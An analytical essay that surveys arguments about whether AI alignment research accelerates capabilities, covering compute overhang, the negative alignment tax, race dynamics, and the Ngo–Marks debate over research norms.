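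Another argument for speed is that alignment research needs advanced models, both to study and to use as researchers, so slowing capabilities would slow alignment as well. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reply that time still matters even if this is true. If development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each model before a new one replaces it, so they would know less about safety at every level of capability.

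The same paper uses Carlsmith's model, in which a developer has a safety range (the level of capability it can handle safely) and a capability frontier (the level it has reached). When the frontier is about to pass the range, the developer has to be able to stop. A test that reveals a danger does little for a company that feels unable to act on the result. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write about nations that race on purpose, but a side effect that intensifies competition would do the same kind of damage. Their calculation assumes that the speed-up applies at every level of capability.

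### Whether early progress prevents a later jump

Christiano has argued that speeding up AI now can slow it down later, when it matters more, because unused potential, or overhang, builds up while nobody is trying very hard. *What just happened?* quotes two passages of this argument. In one, he says that if language-model agents are weak only because few people have invested in them, this leaves "dry tinder". Once the incentives grow, investment will rise quickly and people will make all the easy improvements at once. In the other, he says that avoiding RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, followed by faster and more abrupt change when they realised their mistake. He would also rather have the training runs that produce transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, since a developer already spending $10 billion has less room to scale up suddenly.

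Suppose that without extra capabilities work today, AI would spend six years at a level too weak to be dangerous and then one year at a nearly dangerous level. The extra work shortens the first stage to three years but uses up the easy improvements, so the second stage lasts two. Dangerous AI arrives after five years instead of seven, but researchers get twice as long with the models most worth studying. Soares would count this as a loss of two years, while Christiano would count it as a gain of one. The example depends on the assumption that progress now leaves less progress for later, whereas Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assume that faster development stays fast.

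Ngo thinks it is more natural to assume that doing things earlier lets people do more later. He points out that Christiano himself expected AI's contribution to AI research to grow gradually, which implies that early gains compound. He also complains that people used overhang arguments to defend speeding up whichever input they worked on, and assumed that some other input would hold progress back. Once people have made this argument for algorithms, investment and public awareness, very little is left that could hold progress back. He calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps".

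Chips are the strongest remaining candidate, because new factories take years to build. If AGI arrives when chips are plentiful, its developers can quickly run many copies, so it might be safer to reach it while chips are scarce. Ngo remembers Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster algorithmic progress would reduce this danger. Ngo was shocked to hear later that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, even though the argument depended on chips staying scarce.

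Ngo's main reply concerns a software-only feedback loop, in which AI systems keep improving AI algorithms without needing more chips. If this happened, a chip shortage would no longer prevent a rapid jump, and work meant to use up the hardware overhang would have brought the jump closer. Ngo doesn't expect such a loop himself, but he complains that many people who now take it seriously, including Christiano, belong to a community that used to rely on the hardware argument.

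Commenters answered that the argument had always been about how fast the final stage would go, not when it would start. Even a software loop needs chips for experiments. Suppose the loop could start in 2028 with 10 million chips or in 2030 with 40 million, and that research speed is proportional to the square root of the number of chips. The earlier loop would run at half the speed, so a transition that would take six months if it started in 2030 would take a year if it started in 2028. Ngo's reply therefore weakens the overhang argument but doesn't refute it.

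The example assumes that the number of chips depends on the date and not on how impressive AI has become. Ngo cites an estimate that AI investment accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and much of that investment might not have happened without the success of chatbots. If early progress attracted enough investment to supply 40 million chips by 2028, the loop would start two years sooner and run just as fast. One commenter thinks something like this is happening, since a software loop now seems likely to coincide with the steepest growth in hardware spending. Another replies that spending would have surged whenever the race began, and that a later start would have made the surge sharper.

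Marks, who defends much of Christiano's record, thinks the overhang arguments look bad or half-baked in retrospect. That criticism seems fair for the versions people actually used. They were based on a real effect, but few people who relied on it seem to have asked whether their own work would also increase the supply of chips.

### Alignment that pays for itself

A reader of Soares's argument argued that even if someone discovers how to align AI, other companies and governments will keep training models, and nothing obliges them to use the discovery. This problem affects all alignment progress.

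*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues for alignment methods that also make models more capable. Huge sums of money are pushing developers towards more capable AI, so such a method would spread without anyone having to be persuaded to care about safety. In the best imaginable case, it would eliminate the risk of extinction and improve capabilities so much that no one could compete without it. A method that improved capabilities would be preferable to one that made models equally safe without affecting their capabilities, because developers could ignore the second.

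The essay also reports a survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% disagreed with the claim that people should not do alignment research that might advance capabilities, although they had expected their colleagues to be more hostile to such work. This shows that the claim is unpopular in the field, but not that it is wrong.

RLHF, the essay's main example, made models less toxic and more useful, and the leading companies all adopted it, probably for commercial reasons. The essay concedes that RLHF will probably not work on much stronger systems and that nobody should keep advancing capabilities in the hope that someone will find better methods. It also cites OpenAI's o1 as strong evidence that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning improves both safety and ability, but OpenAI hasn't published enough about o1's rewards to support this.

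The strategy assumes that developers can't keep the profitable part of a method and leave out the part that makes it safe. In a comment under *The case for a negative alignment tax*, one reader doubts this even for RLHF. The reader expects that a model would become more capable if a company told its raters to reward only helpful answers and ignore harmlessness. If so, harmlessness training makes a model less capable than it could be, even if full RLHF is better than none. Developers have already split feedback on reasoning steps in this way, by replacing human labelers with automatic labels.

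A second commenter points out that companies compare a method with other uses of the same money. If a safety method costs $10 million and raises a model's score by two points, while $10 million of ordinary training would raise it by three, the company still ends up with a score one point lower by choosing the safety method. Published measurements of the tax usually compare a model before and after training, so they don't include this loss.

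A third commenter argues that alignment work might improve every current product while the easiest AGI to build remained dangerous. In that case, the negative tax on products would bring in money and speed up the race without making the safe design easier to build. The essay replies that a method powerful enough to move developers towards the safe design would be good, which is true but assumes that such a method exists.

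Methods that slow development may have the opposite problem. One argument from 2026 is that, without regulation, safety research can put the least careful developers in the lead, because careful companies adopt new safeguards and slow down while reckless ones don't. The more capable models then attract more investment and do more to help build their successors, which widens the gap. Suppose two companies start with equally capable models and improve them by 50% a year, until a new safeguard lowers the careful company's rate to 40%. Five years later, the reckless company's models are 41% ahead, not counting the effect of any extra investment.

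The writer thinks the weakest premise is perhaps that caution slows a company down, and acknowledges that the top companies currently have similar capabilities despite different attitudes to safety. The premise also conflicts with the claim that misalignment keeps companies from releasing products. A safeguard that prevents a disastrous release might leave the careful company further ahead. The danger is greatest for safeguards against problems that customers never see, because a careless company saves money by skipping them and loses nothing until something goes badly wrong.

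As a remedy, the writer proposes regulation that requires all developers to adopt the same safeguards, along with more spending on lobbying and policy. Such rules would matter less for methods with a negative alignment tax, since careless developers would adopt them anyway to make their models more capable. Whether the result is an improvement depends on whether the alignment they gain still works at that higher level of capability.

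### Ngo's alternative to marginal impact

With all these arguments, people can choose the assumptions that favour what they already want to do. In *What just happened?*, Ngo concludes that alignment researchers should largely stop choosing work by its marginal impact, meaning the difference that one more person or project would make. He compares this approach to that of an investor who believes the stock market is in a bubble but plans to buy now and sell before prices fall. The plan could work, but it depends on predicting what everyone else will do, and every investor who tries it makes the bubble bigger.

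Ngo suggests that people decide as if they were choosing for many others too, because others may copy the decision or reach it by the same reasoning. Someone tempted to join a reckless company to restrain it would have to ask what would happen if everyone with similar worries did the same. He also wants people to say publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, and to admit it when events prove those beliefs wrong. For example, if Amodei had publicly discussed an intention for Anthropic not to advance capabilities, employees and outsiders could have responded when the company began advancing them.

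Ngo thinks research is robustly valuable if it aims at deep scientific understanding and the people doing it have integrity. His idea of integrity includes being willing to criticise powerful people and to give up money or influence.

His rule about deciding for others can lead to conclusions he doesn't expect. One commenter used it to defend working at AI companies, arguing that if everyone who feared AI left, people without that fear would build it. Following the rule also means making sacrifices for little reward. In early 2023, another commenter's research group discussed several ways to get better results from language models, including letting them write out their reasoning, and published none of them. The group received almost no credit for its restraint and had trouble raising money.

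In the same discussion, Ngo went further and proposed treating appeals to hard-to-evaluate alternatives as rationalisation unless the speaker has shown a lot of integrity. A critic agreed that such appeals are often self-serving, but saw no good substitute for them and feared that a strict norm would rule out too many useful plans. The critic has a point, because Ngo's own advice relies on a hard-to-evaluate forecast that understanding will do more good than harm.

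Ngo singles out Anthropic's early interpretability work for praise, but engineers later used its study of induction heads to design H3. Aiming at understanding therefore doesn't keep alignment research separate from capabilities research. It may still be the better choice if alignment needs deep explanations more than capabilities do, since engineers can often improve a model by trial and error without knowing why the change worked.

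### Marks's objection and the weapons engineers

Marks objects that Ngo's approach would lead to bad science. People who study either alignment or capabilities keep running into questions that belong to the other, and Marks thinks many alignment researchers already avoid questions that seem to be "just" about capabilities. Others study these questions but keep the work secret, which he thinks also holds science back.

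Ngo answered that he doesn't want such restrictions, which is why he proposes a more scientific approach instead of a stricter definition of alignment research. He praised research into why some networks suddenly begin to generalise long after memorising their training data, and into why a network's errors can rise and then fall again as it grows, even though he considers the second topic much more relevant to capabilities. Marks's objection therefore applies less to Ngo than to an older norm of avoiding anything that might advance capabilities.

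They still disagree about how to recognise progress. Marks wants practical applications, because they expose results that only seemed important. He says many interpretability researchers think their own field is full of shoddy work, and he suspects that Ngo overrates his own ability to identify real insight by reasoning about it. Ngo thinks that asking only whether a method works yields very little information, and would rather have researchers pay attention to puzzling details. Ngo's standard leaves more room for ideas with no immediate use, but it also makes funders more likely to support work that never becomes useful.

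Ngo also compared the present situation with the years before the First World War, when each country could give sensible reasons for arming itself. Marks replied that not everyone involved in a war is trying to help one side win. He thought alignment researchers at AI companies might be more like engineers who improve the aim of weapons. These engineers hope to spare civilians but know that more accurate weapons also make the army more effective.

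Ngo liked the analogy and extended it to a movement that sees the war coming and warns so vividly about modern weapons that several governments set up departments to develop them. Some of the movement's leaders join those departments to work on targeting, and their weapons are so precise that they attract hundreds of billions in new investment. Newcomers who want to prevent the war now routinely go into targeting. Each improvement may spare civilians in a given attack, but the movement can no longer tell members who are trying to prevent a war from those who have found a respectable reason to build weapons.

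The analogy clarifies the engineers' problem but doesn't solve it. Better aim saves lives if the number of attacks stays about the same, but it may lead to more deaths if it makes governments more willing to go to war. Engineers can measure accuracy on a test range, but they have no comparable way to measure its effect on the decision to go to war. Alignment researchers face a similar problem when they can measure how much better a model behaves but not how much sooner their work will lead to the next model.

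Marks checks his own motives by asking whether he would be glad for every AI developer to know about his work. If so, he is probably not doing it mainly to help Anthropic win. He admits that his publishing less may be a bad sign by that test, though some of his results depend on confidential details of Anthropic's training. Ngo thinks Marks has trouble publishing because of the kind of work he does, and expects that researchers who improved the aim of weapons would have the same trouble.
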